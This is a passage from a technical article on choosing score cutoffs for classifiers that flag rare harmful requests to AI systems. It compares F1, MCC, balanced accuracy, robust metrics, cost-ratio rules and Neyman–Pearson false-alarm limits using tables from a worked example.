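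Between those two base rates, the likelihood-ratio cutoff rose from 1.7 to 19.7 and recall fell from 77% to 32%. The next table shows the same pattern in the running example. Its likelihood-ratio cutoffs come from Holzmann and Klar, and the other columns follow from those cutoffs.

| Base rate π | Probability cutoff p | Likelihood-ratio cutoff δ | Score cutoff | Recall | Precision | Best MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
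| 1 in 10 | 0.44 | 6.9 | 2.15 | 80% | 85% | 0.81 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.36 | 56 | 2.84 | 56% | 72% | 0.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.28 | 395 | 3.49 | 31% | 57% | 0.42 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.20 | 2,540 | 4.11 | 13% | 41% | 0.23 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 14,100 | 4.68 | 5% | 25% | 0.11 |
| 1 in a million | 0.06 | 58,400 | 5.16 | 1.5% | 11% | 0.04 |

In every row, the MCC cutoff is stricter than the F1 cutoff for the same traffic. The F1 cutoff is half of F1, which is an average of precision and recall, while the MCC cutoff is roughly half of precision. At these base rates the best classifiers have higher precision than recall, so half of precision is more than half of F1.

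Small samples make the MCC cutoff unreliable too. Holzmann and Klar ran their simulation 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes, with 2.5% of cases positive. In samples of 500, which contain about 12 positives, the likelihood-ratio cutoff averaged 17.6 with a standard deviation of 13.5. In samples of 128,000, it averaged 12.4 with a standard deviation of 2.2. The winner's curse also inflated the best MCC in the small samples, to 0.53 compared with 0.42 in the large ones.

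### A finite limit, but a distant one

As the base rate approaches zero, the likelihood-ratio cutoffs for F1 and Cohen's kappa both grow without bound. Kappa measures how far the decisions agree with the true labels beyond the agreement expected by chance. For rare harms, its cutoff is almost the same as F1's. In the running example, the cutoff is a likelihood ratio of 5,267 for kappa and about 5,300 for F1.

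MCC is different. Once false positives far outnumber true positives, q is nearly equal to the false positive rate f, and

MCC ≈ √π × (r − f) / √[f(1 − f)]

where r is recall. The base rate now only multiplies the expression, so it no longer affects which cutoff is best. F1 in the same situation is about 2πr/f, and for two normal curves r/f keeps rising as the cutoff goes up. The square root in MCC halves the reward for reducing f on a logarithmic scale, and r/√f reaches a peak and then falls.

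The limit depends heavily on how good the classifier is. In Holzmann and Klar's tables, it is a likelihood ratio of 2.6 when the mean scores are one standard deviation apart, 10.5 at one and a half, 110 at two and about 178,000 at three. With the good classifier of the running example, the F1 cutoff rises above the MCC cutoff only when harm is rarer than 1 in 10 million. At that base rate, recall at the MCC cutoff is already below 1%, so the limit is little help.

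The limit also depends on the shape of the curves. If some harmful requests had scores that no benign request reaches, there would be no finite limit. Holzmann and Klar call a metric robust only if its likelihood-ratio cutoff has a single upper bound that holds for all score distributions and all base rates up to one half. MCC, kappa and F1 are not robust by this definition.

### Weak classifiers

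A classifier with no information flags harmful and benign requests at the same rate, so r − f and MCC are both zero however much it flags. In *The Dutch Draw*, van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) derived the expected score of random flagging for many metrics, as a minimum that any real classifier should beat. For MCC, kappa and Youden's J (another name for informedness), this minimum is zero whatever share of requests is flagged.

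Unlike F1, MCC therefore does not reward flagging everything, but maximising it can still produce an enormous number of flags if the classifier is slightly informative. The table shows the MCC-optimal decision at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 for normal curves different distances apart.

| Distance between the means | Chance of ranking correctly | Likelihood-ratio cutoff δ | Share of traffic flagged | Recall |
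|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 1.25 | 24% | 42% |
| 1 | 76% | 2.6 | 7.4% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 10.5 | 1.0% | 21% |
| 2 | 92% | 109 | 0.04% | 9% |
| 3 | 98% | 14,100 | 0.0002% | 5% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 47,000 | 0.0004% | 24% |

With the means one standard deviation apart, the cutoff that maximises MCC flags 740,000 of the ten million requests, whereas the cutoff that maximises F1 flags about 350. As the distance shrinks towards zero, the share of traffic flagged by the MCC cutoff approaches half. If a developer uses MCC to tune a classifier for a new category of harm, a weak classifier could produce a very large number of false positives, and a strong one could produce almost no flags.

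### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Youden's J equals twice balanced accuracy minus one, so both have the same best cutoff. Both give equal weight to recall and the share of benign requests let through, so the best likelihood-ratio cutoff is 1 at any base rate. At that cutoff, the system flags every request whose probability of being harmful is above the base rate.

In the running example, that means a score of 1.5. The system flags 93 of the 100 harmful requests and about 668,000 benign ones (6.7%). Only one flag in about 7,200 is correct, yet balanced accuracy is 0.93. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) points out that balanced accuracy does not reflect such poor precision.

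*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) explains that balanced accuracy is equivalent to weighting each error by the inverse of how common the true class is. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, missing one harmful request counts as much as flagging 99,999 benign ones. If harmful requests became ten times rarer, each miss would count about ten times as much relative to a false alarm. An operator might choose such a weighting for some catastrophic harms, but there is no reason for it to depend on how rare harmful requests are.

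The G-mean has nearly the same cutoff. That cutoff is also exactly 1 for the normal curves of the running example, and it was 1.03 and 1.12 in two of Holzmann and Klar's examples with unequal spreads, again at every base rate.

### The dispute over MCC as a single score

*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) argues that accuracy and F1 can give inflated results on imbalanced data, while MCC is high only if the classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. For example, if 95% of cases are positive, a system that flags everything has an F1 of 0.97, even though it doesn't distinguish positives from negatives. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes MCC as the standard metric in place of the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random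 positive case scores higher than a random negative one. In medical AI, the February 2026 review *TRIAGE* also recommends MCC for imbalanced data, but acknowledges that the field has no agreed standard.

This argument is weaker for misuse classifiers, because their positive class is the rare one. Flagging everything in the running example gives an F1 close to zero, which is clearly a poor score.

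True negatives, the fourth cell, also contribute very little to MCC when harm is rare. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves that if the other three counts stay fixed while true negatives grow without limit, MCC approaches the square root of precision times recall. A 2026 revision adds a proof checked by the software Lean and notes that ecologists already knew the result under other names. Ecologists compare how often two species occur at the same sites, and they did not want a comparison of meadow flowers to change because someone added sites in swamps and cities, where neither grows.

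In the running example at a cutoff of 3.09, the square root of 46% times 0.46% is 0.046, the same as MCC to three decimals. F1 and MCC are then two ways of averaging precision and recall, and neither depends much on the ten million requests that the system correctly leaves alone. True negatives still affect MCC when a system flags a large share of traffic. A classifier with no information could raise its F1, or the square root of its precision times recall, by flagging everything, but this would not raise its MCC.

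MCC values are also hard to interpret at low base rates. *TRIAGE* describes a value near 0 as random guessing, but the best possible MCC in the running example is only 0.11, at a cutoff where a flagged request is about 25,000 times as likely to be harmful as a random one. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (Itaya, Tamura and colleagues, 2024) is otherwise favourable to MCC, but lists as a drawback that it depends on the base rate, which makes results from different datasets hard to compare. The paper also warns that many studies compare MCC values without any measure of uncertainty. It derives confidence intervals, preferring a transformation that allows for the skewed way MCC varies between samples. The intervals matter here because the best MCC in the running example is based on about five true positives.

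Holzmann and Klar object that researchers often take one table of results and ask which metric describes it best, even though choosing the cutoff to maximise each metric would have produced a different table. In one of their simulations with 30% positive cases, three cutoffs for the same classifier each scored best on a different metric. They advise using a metric to choose each method's best cutoff and then to rank the methods at those cutoffs, rather than interpreting the metric's value itself. To compare classifiers before choosing a cutoff, they recommend starting with the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate and does not depend on the base rate, and then plotting precision at the base rates expected in use.

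Ferrer rejects both F-beta and MCC in favour of the average cost of a system's errors, with costs that the operator sets directly. One of Ferrer's objections to F-beta is that when two systems have the same weighted total of errors, it gives a higher score to the one that flags more, whether or not the flags are correct.

### Robust versions

Holzmann and Klar propose a compromise that keeps the familiar metrics but stops the cutoff from rising too far. MCC favours few flags because its denominator contains √[q(1 − q)], which shrinks towards zero as the system flags less. Their robust MCC adds a constant d inside the root. Apart from a factor that does not affect the cutoff, it is

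q(P − π) / √[d + q(1 − q)]

Setting d to zero gives the ordinary MCC, and as d grows the metric turns into Youden's J. Once the share flagged is well below d, flagging fewer cases barely changes the denominator, so a stricter cutoff can do little to raise the metric. The likelihood-ratio cutoff cannot exceed 1 + 1/(2d) when the base rate is at most one half.

The simplest robust F1 adds a constant d₀ to the denominator, which is otherwise the share of traffic flagged plus the share that is harmful. In the running example, d₀ = 0.1 adds the equivalent of a million requests to the denominator, so a few thousand extra false positives have little effect on the score. The cutoff cannot exceed 1/d₀. Kappa has a similar robust version, with a maximum cutoff of 1 + 1/d.

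These limits hold for any score distributions, and they guarantee a minimum recall that does not depend on the base rate. With d = 0.1, the robust MCC cutoff cannot exceed a likelihood ratio of 6, and about 82% of the harmful requests in the running example have a ratio above 6. The guaranteed minimum is zero if no harmful request has a likelihood ratio as high as the limit. For a fitted classifier, the guarantee also requires that higher scores always mean stronger evidence of harm.

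The table compares the cutoffs on the ten million requests.

| Metric to maximise | Likelihood-ratio cutoff δ | Score cutoff | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 14,100 | 4.68 | 5 | 14 |
| F1 or kappa | 5,300 | 4.36 | 9 | 66 |
| Robust MCC, d = 0.01 | 22 | 2.54 | 68 | 56,000 |
| Robust F1, d₀ = 0.1 | 6.9 | 2.15 | 80 | 160,000 |
| Robust MCC, d = 0.1 | 4.2 | 1.98 | 85 | 241,000 |
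| Balanced accuracy or Youden's J | 1 | 1.50 | 93 | 668,000 |

The robust metrics recover most of the lost recall but greatly reduce precision. The tradeoff was less severe in Holzmann and Klar's credit data, where defaults are far more common than serious misuse. When they cut the share of defaulters from 6.7% to 1.4%, the recall of a random forest tuned by MCC fell from 54% to 25%. With tuning by robust MCC (d = 0.1), recall fell only from 67% to 62%. At the lower base rate, the robust cutoff wrongly flagged 10% of the reliable borrowers, compared with 2% for the MCC cutoff, and its precision was about 8%, compared with 16%.

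The robust cutoff also needed less data to stabilise. In samples of 2,000 or more, it varied about as much, relative to its own size, as the ordinary MCC cutoff did with four times as many cases. With only a dozen positives, both cutoffs were unstable.

An operator who uses a robust metric has to choose its constant, and for rare harms the best cutoff depends almost entirely on that choice. In the running example, 3.09 is the best cutoff only if d is about 0.001, or d₀ about 0.003. The metric itself provides no basis for preferring those values to 0.1. Holzmann and Klar suggest trying several values and looking at the recall and false positive rate each produces, so the operator ends up judging the trade-off directly.

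A fixed constant also implies a different trade-off at each base rate. With d = 0.1 and 1 in 100,000 requests harmful, the system flags about 2,800 benign requests for every harmful one it catches. If the base rate falls to 1 in a million, the cutoff barely moves, and the system flags about 28,000 benign requests per harmful one caught.

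## Choosing the cutoff from the cost of each error

An operator who picks the constant in a robust metric indirectly decides how many false alarms a catch is worth. The operator can also choose that number first and calculate the cutoff from it. This number, the cost ratio k, is how many wrongly flagged benign requests are as bad as one missed harmful request. In the running example, a cost ratio of 10,000 puts the cutoff at a score of 2.27. The system then flags 77 of the 100 harmful requests and about 117,000 benign ones, compared with 9 harmful and 66 benign requests at the F1 cutoff.

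### The rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the rule. Suppose that right decisions cost nothing, a false positive costs C_FP and a false negative costs C_FN, so that k = C_FN/C_FP. Take a request that has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is benign, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of letting it through is p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

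(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 1 / (1 + k)

Expressed as odds, the cutoff for a cost ratio of k is 1 to k. A ratio of 9 gives a probability cutoff of 10%, and a ratio of 10,000 gives about 0.01%. Odds and probabilities are easy to mix up. A comment in scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* cites Elkan for a cutoff of 1/5 when one error costs five times as much as the other, but the formula gives 1/6. At cost ratios in the thousands, this mistake makes no practical difference.

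Correct decisions can have costs too. For instance, a person may have to review every flag, including the correct ones. The rule still works if C_FP is the extra cost of flagging a benign request instead of letting it through, and C_FN is the extra cost of letting a harmful request through instead of flagging it. Elkan requires both to be positive, since otherwise the best policy is to flag everything or nothing. The cutoff depends on the costs of the four possible outcomes only through k.

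C_FN is therefore the harm a flag would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the user goes on to do. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a medical example. A drug reduces a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth and has a 1% chance of causing an equally serious side effect. The patient should take it only if their risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth, the cutoff would be 5%. Similarly, if refusing a harmful request prevents the harm only one time in ten, because most users find the information elsewhere, the cost ratio is a tenth of what it would be if refusing always prevented the harm.

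Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. A dataset of German loan applicants comes with a table that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. Correcting the table leaves the cutoff for refusing a loan at a 1 in 6 chance of default, because the cutoff depends only on differences between costs. But the original table gives the wrong totals for comparing groups with different shares of defaulters. An AI developer could make the same mistake when comparing total costs between weeks with different amounts of misuse.

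### What changes with the base rate

The probability cutoff 1/(1 + k) contains neither the base rate nor anything about the classifier. The likelihood-ratio cutoff does contain the base rate. Putting odds of 1 to k into the conversion formula gives

δ = (1 − π) / (π × k)

The table applies a cost ratio of 10,000 to the two score curves of the running example at four base rates.

| Base rate π | Probability cutoff p | Likelihood-ratio cutoff δ | Score cutoff | Recall | False positive rate |
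|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.73 | 99% | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 100 | 3.04 | 49% | 0.12% |

Recall also falls under the cost-based cutoff as the base rate falls. As the base rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the likelihood-ratio cutoff δ rises 100-fold under the cost-based rule, but only about 20-fold under F1. A rising δ is not a fault in itself. When harmful requests are rarer, the same number of false alarms comes with fewer correct detections, so a system with fixed error costs should require more evidence before it flags a request.

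Low recall can also be right when misses do little harm. If a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff in the running example is a probability of 0.5, where the system catches one in a hundred harmful requests. That might be sensible for a category such as mild rudeness.

### The cost ratio behind an F1 cutoff

Since the F1-optimal probability cutoff is half the best F1, written F, it corresponds to a cost ratio too. Setting F/2 equal to 1/(1 + k) gives

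k = (2 − F) / F

An operator who maximises F1 therefore makes the same decisions as one who minimises cost at this ratio. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) proves more generally that the best classifier for F-beta is also the best for a problem with fixed error costs. Those costs depend on the best achievable F-beta, so they are unknown until that value has been found.

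For the five base rates in the earlier F1 table, the implied cost ratios are:

| Base rate π | Best F1 | Implied cost ratio k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.83 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.63 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.41 | 3.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.22 | 8.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.10 | 19 |

In the last row, a missed harmful request counts as much as 19 false alarms. That ratio might suit a spam filter, but it is hard to defend for a classifier that detects requests for help with a biological weapon.

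The implied ratio also depends on how good the classifier is. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it is about 168 when the means of the two score curves are two standard deviations apart, 19 when they are three apart and 4.3 when they are four apart. A developer who improves the classifier and retunes it for F1 therefore treats each miss as less serious than before, although the harm has not changed. The ratio depends on the traffic too. Adding 100 crude, easily caught requests to the running example raises F1 to 0.67 and lowers the implied ratio from 19 to 2.

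F1 cannot exceed 1, so the implied ratio is never below 1. Maximising F1 therefore never treats a false alarm as worse than a miss, even in applications where it is.

Other cutoffs also imply cost ratios. In the running example, the MCC cutoff corresponds to a cost ratio of about 7, and the cutoff of 3.09, which wrongly flags 0.1% of benign requests, to one of about 850.

### The running example at six cost ratios

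The next table gives the best cutoff for each of six cost ratios and compares its total cost with the cost of using the F1 cutoff of 4.36 and the cost of using no filter. One wrongly flagged benign request counts as one unit of cost.

| Cost ratio k | Likelihood-ratio cutoff δ | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | Total cost | Total cost at the F1 cutoff | Total cost with no filter |
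|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,999 | 1 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 157 | 100 |
| 19 | 5,300 | 9 | 66 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 21 | 716 | 8,600 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 49 | 12,000 | 63,000 | 91,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 77 | 117,000 | 349,000 | 913,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 93 | 668,000 | 1,336,000 | 9,125,000 | 10,000,000 |

At a cost ratio of 10,000, the cost-based cutoff has a total cost of about 349,000, with 232,000 from the 23 misses and 117,000 from false alarms. The F1 cutoff produces hardly any false alarms, but its 91 misses bring the total to 913,000. That is only 9% lower than the cost of having no filter, while the cost-based cutoff's total is 65% lower.

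The F1 cutoff and the cost-based cutoff are the same when a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. For ratios between roughly 4 and 140, the F1 cutoff's cost is within about 10% of the minimum. At a ratio of 1, it is worse than no filter, because it catches 9 harmful requests but raises 66 false alarms. It becomes better than no filter at a ratio of about 8.

Accuracy also implies a ratio of 1. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at the machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, and more than half of the relevant papers at each used it.

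Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, compared the two kinds of cutoff on real data. They trained a random forest on each of five datasets: two of network intrusions and one each of card fraud, phishing and flaws in source code. For each dataset, they found the cutoff with the highest F1 and the cutoffs with the lowest cost at ratios of 0.1, 1 and 10. At ratios of 0.1 and 10, the cost-based cutoffs reduced costs by 10% to 86%, with an average of 49%.

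At a ratio of 1, they saved nothing on three datasets, 11% on card fraud and 17% on source code. The formula for the implied ratio explains why. Applied to the precision and recall that Marwah and colleagues report, it gives ratios for the F1 cutoffs of 1.0 to 1.1 on the three datasets with no saving, 1.5 on card fraud and 2.4 on source code. The F1 cutoff added no cost where the classifier was nearly perfect, because the implied ratio was then close to the true ratio of 1.

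The size of the savings is weaker evidence, because Marwah and colleagues chose the three ratios only for illustration. A cost-based cutoff also has a built-in advantage when results are measured by cost. In addition, the base rates in their data were far higher than those of serious misuse. Even in the card data, which had the lowest base rate, about 1 in 580 transactions was fraudulent.

### Expected cost and net benefit as metrics

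The costs used to set the cutoff can also measure how well a system does. Ferrer prefers a version of expected cost that divides the system's average cost by the average cost of flagging everything or flagging nothing, whichever is lower. A value above 1 means that the operator would do better without the classifier. In the running example at a cost ratio of 10,000, this normalised cost is 0.35 at the best cutoff and 0.91 at the F1 cutoff. At a ratio of 1, it is 1.57 at the F1 cutoff, a problem that is not obvious from the F1 of 0.10.

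One of Ferrer's examples has 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and a system that misses 10 positives and wrongly flags 90 negatives. If the two errors cost the same, the system is no better than one that flags nothing, since both make 100 errors. Yet its F1 is 0.64, compared with 0.18 for flagging everything. Ferrer found that for good systems F1 agrees better with expected cost when a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. This fits the cost ratio implied by maximizing F1, which is 2 when F1 is about 0.67. For rare harms F1 is much lower, so the implied ratio is well above 2.

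Expected cost also works when the operator has more than two possible actions. Suppose the system can let a request through, refuse it or send it to a slower second classifier that never makes a mistake. A miss costs 10,000, a wrong refusal costs 1 and a second check costs 0.01. If the request is harmful with probability p, the expected costs are 10,000p for letting it through, 1 − p for refusing it and 0.01 for checking it. Expected cost is lowest when the system lets through requests with p below one in a million, refuses those with p above 99% and checks the rest.

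This is a cascade with two cutoffs, like the one Google's researchers built for Gemini. In the running example, it would send about 2.3 million requests to the second classifier and miss only one harmful request. The total cost would be about 35,000, a tenth of the cost with a single cutoff. These figures assume the second classifier makes no mistakes, so the saving would be smaller in practice.

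Medical researchers use a closely related measure called net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It rests on the idea that the risk at which a patient would choose treatment shows how that patient weighs a missed disease against an unnecessary treatment. For example, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that choosing treatment once the risk reaches 5% means regarding an untreated disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. The F1 cutoff in the running example is also 5%, so it implies the same 19-to-1 ratio.

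With n for the number of cases, the formula is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

where p is the probability cutoff, so that p/(1 − p) equals 1/k. Vickers and colleagues compare it to a trader's profit after converting currencies: true positives are the income, false positives are the expenses, and the cost ratio is the exchange rate. In the running example at a ratio of 10,000, the 117,000 false alarms cancel out about 12 of the 77 catches. The filter is worth as much as one that catches 65 harmful requests with no false alarms. The F1 cutoff is worth fewer than 9.

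A decision curve plots net benefit against the probability cutoff, alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Net benefit and expected cost rank classifiers in the same order when the traffic and the cost ratio are fixed, so the choice between them is mainly about presentation. Ferrer prefers the normalised cost because a value of 1 always marks a useless system. The highest possible net benefit equals the base rate, which is 0.00001 in the running example, and few readers could interpret a result such as 0.0000065. Dividing net benefit by the base rate solves that problem, but *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that decision scientists object, because how useful a test can be depends on how common the disease is.

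Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that wrong probabilities cannot score better on average than the correct ones. It should also either ignore the consequences of errors or account for them correctly. F1 was the only measure that failed both criteria. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), also reports this finding.

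Their case study shows why the first criterion matters. The ADNEX model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and it underestimated that chance in data from 894 women. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, all the strictly proper measures improved, but most of the summary measures based on yes-or-no decisions got noticeably worse. A developer who relied on the summary measures could have rejected the correction.

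### Nobody knows the cost of a rare catastrophe

Every cutoff implies some cost ratio between misses and false alarms. Many developers would find it hard to state that ratio, for example to say whether helping one person towards a biological weapon is as bad as refusing ten thousand biology students or ten million. Operators who use F1 accept whatever ratio results from the classifier and the traffic, though F1 may look attractive because they don't have to state a ratio themselves. Vickers and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. If no one can say whether a 40% risk of cancer is high enough to justify a biopsy, the prediction cannot guide the decision.

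When the exact cost ratio is unknown, a plausible range may be enough. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries agreed that advanced surgery is never justified below a 5% chance of malignancy and always justified above 40%, which correspond to cost ratios of 19 and 1.5. The model had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on no one across that whole range, so the clinicians could see that it was useful without agreeing on a single ratio.

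Flores and colleagues developed scores that average the cost over such a range. The usual Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is equivalent to averaging the cost over all probability cutoffs from 0 to 1. That average is almost useless for serious misuse, because 99% of the weight falls on cost ratios below 99. Their version of the score includes only the cutoffs the user considers plausible.

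They tested it on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors can prescribe the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but recommendations differ on whether the cutoff should be a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One of the four models, trained with a focus on risks around 2%, scored worst over the full range of cutoffs but best between 1.66% and 3%, where its average cost was about 20% lower than the others'.

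For rare harms, the plausible range may be much wider. The table shows what happens in the running example if an operator sets the cutoff for a ratio of 10,000 but the true ratio differs.

| True cost ratio | Lowest possible cost | Cost at the cutoff for 10,000 | Cost at the F1 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63,000 | 140,000 | 91,000 |
| 3,000 | 149,000 | 186,000 | 274,000 |
| 10,000 | 349,000 | 349,000 | 913,000 |
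| 30,000 | 694,000 | 813,000 | 2,738,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,336,000 | 2,436,000 | 9,125,000 |

A guess that is wrong by a factor of three raises costs to about 17% to 25% above the minimum, and one that is wrong by a factor of ten roughly doubles them. When the true ratio is 1,000, the operator would have done better with F1, or with no filter, which costs 100,000. The cutoff for a ratio of 10,000 does better than the F1 cutoff at any true ratio above about 1,700, so a rough guess is better than F1 only if the operator is fairly sure that misses are very costly.

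An operator who can assign probabilities to different ratios needs only the average ratio, weighted by those probabilities, because the total cost rises linearly with k. If 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 are equally likely, the average is 37,000, and the best cutoff catches 88 harmful requests and flags about 335,000 benign ones. But 90% of that average comes from the highest figure. For catastrophic harms, people who disagree about the worst case will also disagree about the cutoff, and averaging doesn't resolve this. A table of results at several ratios at least shows them how much their disagreement affects the results.

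### Harms of different severity

Using a single cost ratio assumes that all harmful requests in a category are equally bad, but real requests vary widely. Suppose that 99 of the 100 harmful requests in the running example have a cost ratio of 1,000, and one has a ratio of a million. The average is about 11,000, so the best single cutoff is close to the cutoff for a ratio of 10,000 and catches about 78 of the 100. But the most harmful request accounts for 91% of the potential harm, and the system has more than a one in five chance of missing it, so recall is a poor guide to how much harm the system prevents.

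Elkan's answer is to let the costs vary from case to case. In an example about card payments, the bank loses the full amount, x dollars, if it approves a fraudulent transaction, and earns 2% of x if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20, because it may prevent more fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Comparing the expected values gives a rule to refuse when

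p ≥ (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is at least 15%, and a $1,000 payment if the chance is at least 3.8%. The same approach would give a misuse classifier a lower probability cutoff for requests that could contribute to mass casualties.

Unlike a bank, which knows the size of each payment, an AI developer has to estimate how much harm a request could do. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) describes Elkan's work with Zadrozny on problems where both the probabilities and the costs are unknown for new cases, so a system has to learn to estimate both. Severity is even harder to learn than whether a request is harmful, because examples of very severe misuse are scarce.

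A simpler option is to run a separate classifier for each kind of harm, each with its own ratio. Marwah and colleagues point out that missing ransomware can be several orders of magnitude worse than making an analyst check a false alarm. They add that for port scanning, which means probing a network for ways in, a false alarm may be as bad as a miss, or worse. Separate classifiers help only if they can distinguish the kinds of harm, and each one adds its own false alarms.

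### Very small probabilities

A cost ratio of 10,000 requires the classifier to distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm from a 1 in 100,000 chance, and few classifiers are calibrated at probabilities that low. To check the calibration, the operator would have to label about 100,000 requests with scores near 1 in 10,000 to find ten harmful ones.

Errors in the probabilities have the same effect as errors in the cost ratio, because the rule compares the odds of harm with 1 to k. If the classifier's probabilities are ten times too low, an operator who intends a ratio of 10,000 is in effect using 1,000. In the running example, the system would catch 49 harmful requests instead of 77, and the total cost would be about 526,000 instead of 349,000. If the probabilities are ten times too high, the cost is about 735,000. Both costs are still lower than the 913,000 at the F1 cutoff. Van Calster and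 colleagues warn that in other settings, poor calibration can make a model worse than treating everyone or no one.

The operator can also try many cutoffs on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This doesn't require accurate probabilities, only scores that rank requests well. Elkan recommends it for naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1 although their ranking tends to be right. If a miss is nine times as costly as an unnecessary operation, the formula gives a cutoff of 10% for ADNEX, but the lowest cost in the data was at 6%, as expected for a model that underestimates risk. In scikit-learn's example with the German loan data, the search chose a cutoff of 0.02 instead of the theoretical 1/6. The cost on test data was 134, compared with 232 at the default cutoff of 0.5.

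The search needs enough harmful examples to work. When scikit-learn's developers repeated it on the data they had used to train the model, the chosen cutoff moved to 0.28, which they attribute to overfitting. The problem is worse when harms are rare. In the earlier sample of 100,000 requests with a single harmful one, at a cost ratio of 10,000, the search puts the cutoff at the harmful request's score if fewer than 10,000 benign requests score higher, and otherwise flags nothing. The result depends almost entirely on one request, as it does with F1.

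Adding more harmful examples from other sources gives a better estimate of recall. The operator can then calculate the expected cost from recall, the false positive rate and an assumed base rate. The less closely the added examples resemble real misuse, the less reliable the recall estimate is.

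## Choosing the cutoff by a limit on false alarms

Many operators cannot say how many false alarms one missed harmful request is worth, but they know roughly how many false alarms their users will tolerate. They can set a maximum false positive rate and choose the lowest cutoff that meets it. Because recall falls as the cutoff rises, this cutoff gives the highest recall within the limit. In the running example, a limit of 0.1% gives the earlier cutoff of 3.09, with a recall of 46%.

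### The Neyman–Pearson rule

The rule comes from hypothesis testing. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, fixed the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, then looked for the test least likely to accept a false one. For a misuse classifier, the hypothesis is that a request is benign, and rejecting it means flagging the request.

Neyman and Pearson proved that, for a given limit on false alarms, the test that catches the most harmful requests uses a cutoff on the likelihood ratio. The reason is the same swapping argument used earlier for MCC and other metrics. If a system flags some requests but lets through others with stronger evidence of harm, swapping them would catch more harmful requests without flagging more benign ones.

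The proof doesn't determine how strict the limit should be. Neyman and Pearson compare the choice to a court weighing the risk of convicting an innocent person against the risk of acquitting a guilty one. They say which error is worse depends on the punishment and the danger to the community, and conclude that the balance "must be left to the investigator".

They also warn that such a rule keeps errors rare in the long run but doesn't show whether a particular hypothesis is true. Similarly, a limit on false alarms doesn't show whether a particular flag is correct. Even with a limit of 0.1%, more than 99% of the flags in the running example are wrong.

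### Why the rule suits rare harms

An operator can set this cutoff without any harmful examples, because the false positive rate depends only on benign scores. Neyman and Pearson's first example, which uses normal curves, shows that the best cutoff can stay the same when the distribution of harmful scores changes. In the running example, 3.09 is the best cutoff under a 0.1% limit whether harmful requests score 2, 3 or 4 on average. Recall would be 14%, 46% or 82% respectively, so the operator still needs harmful examples to estimate it.

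The operator hardly needs labels for benign requests either, because the share of all traffic that the system flags differs from the false positive rate by at most the base rate π. At the cutoff of 3.09, the system flags 0.1005% of all traffic and 0.1% of benign traffic. The operator can therefore set the cutoff at the score that one request in a thousand exceeds in a large sample of unlabelled traffic. This shortcut fails only when the limit is nearly as small as the base rate.

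### Setting the cutoff from a sample

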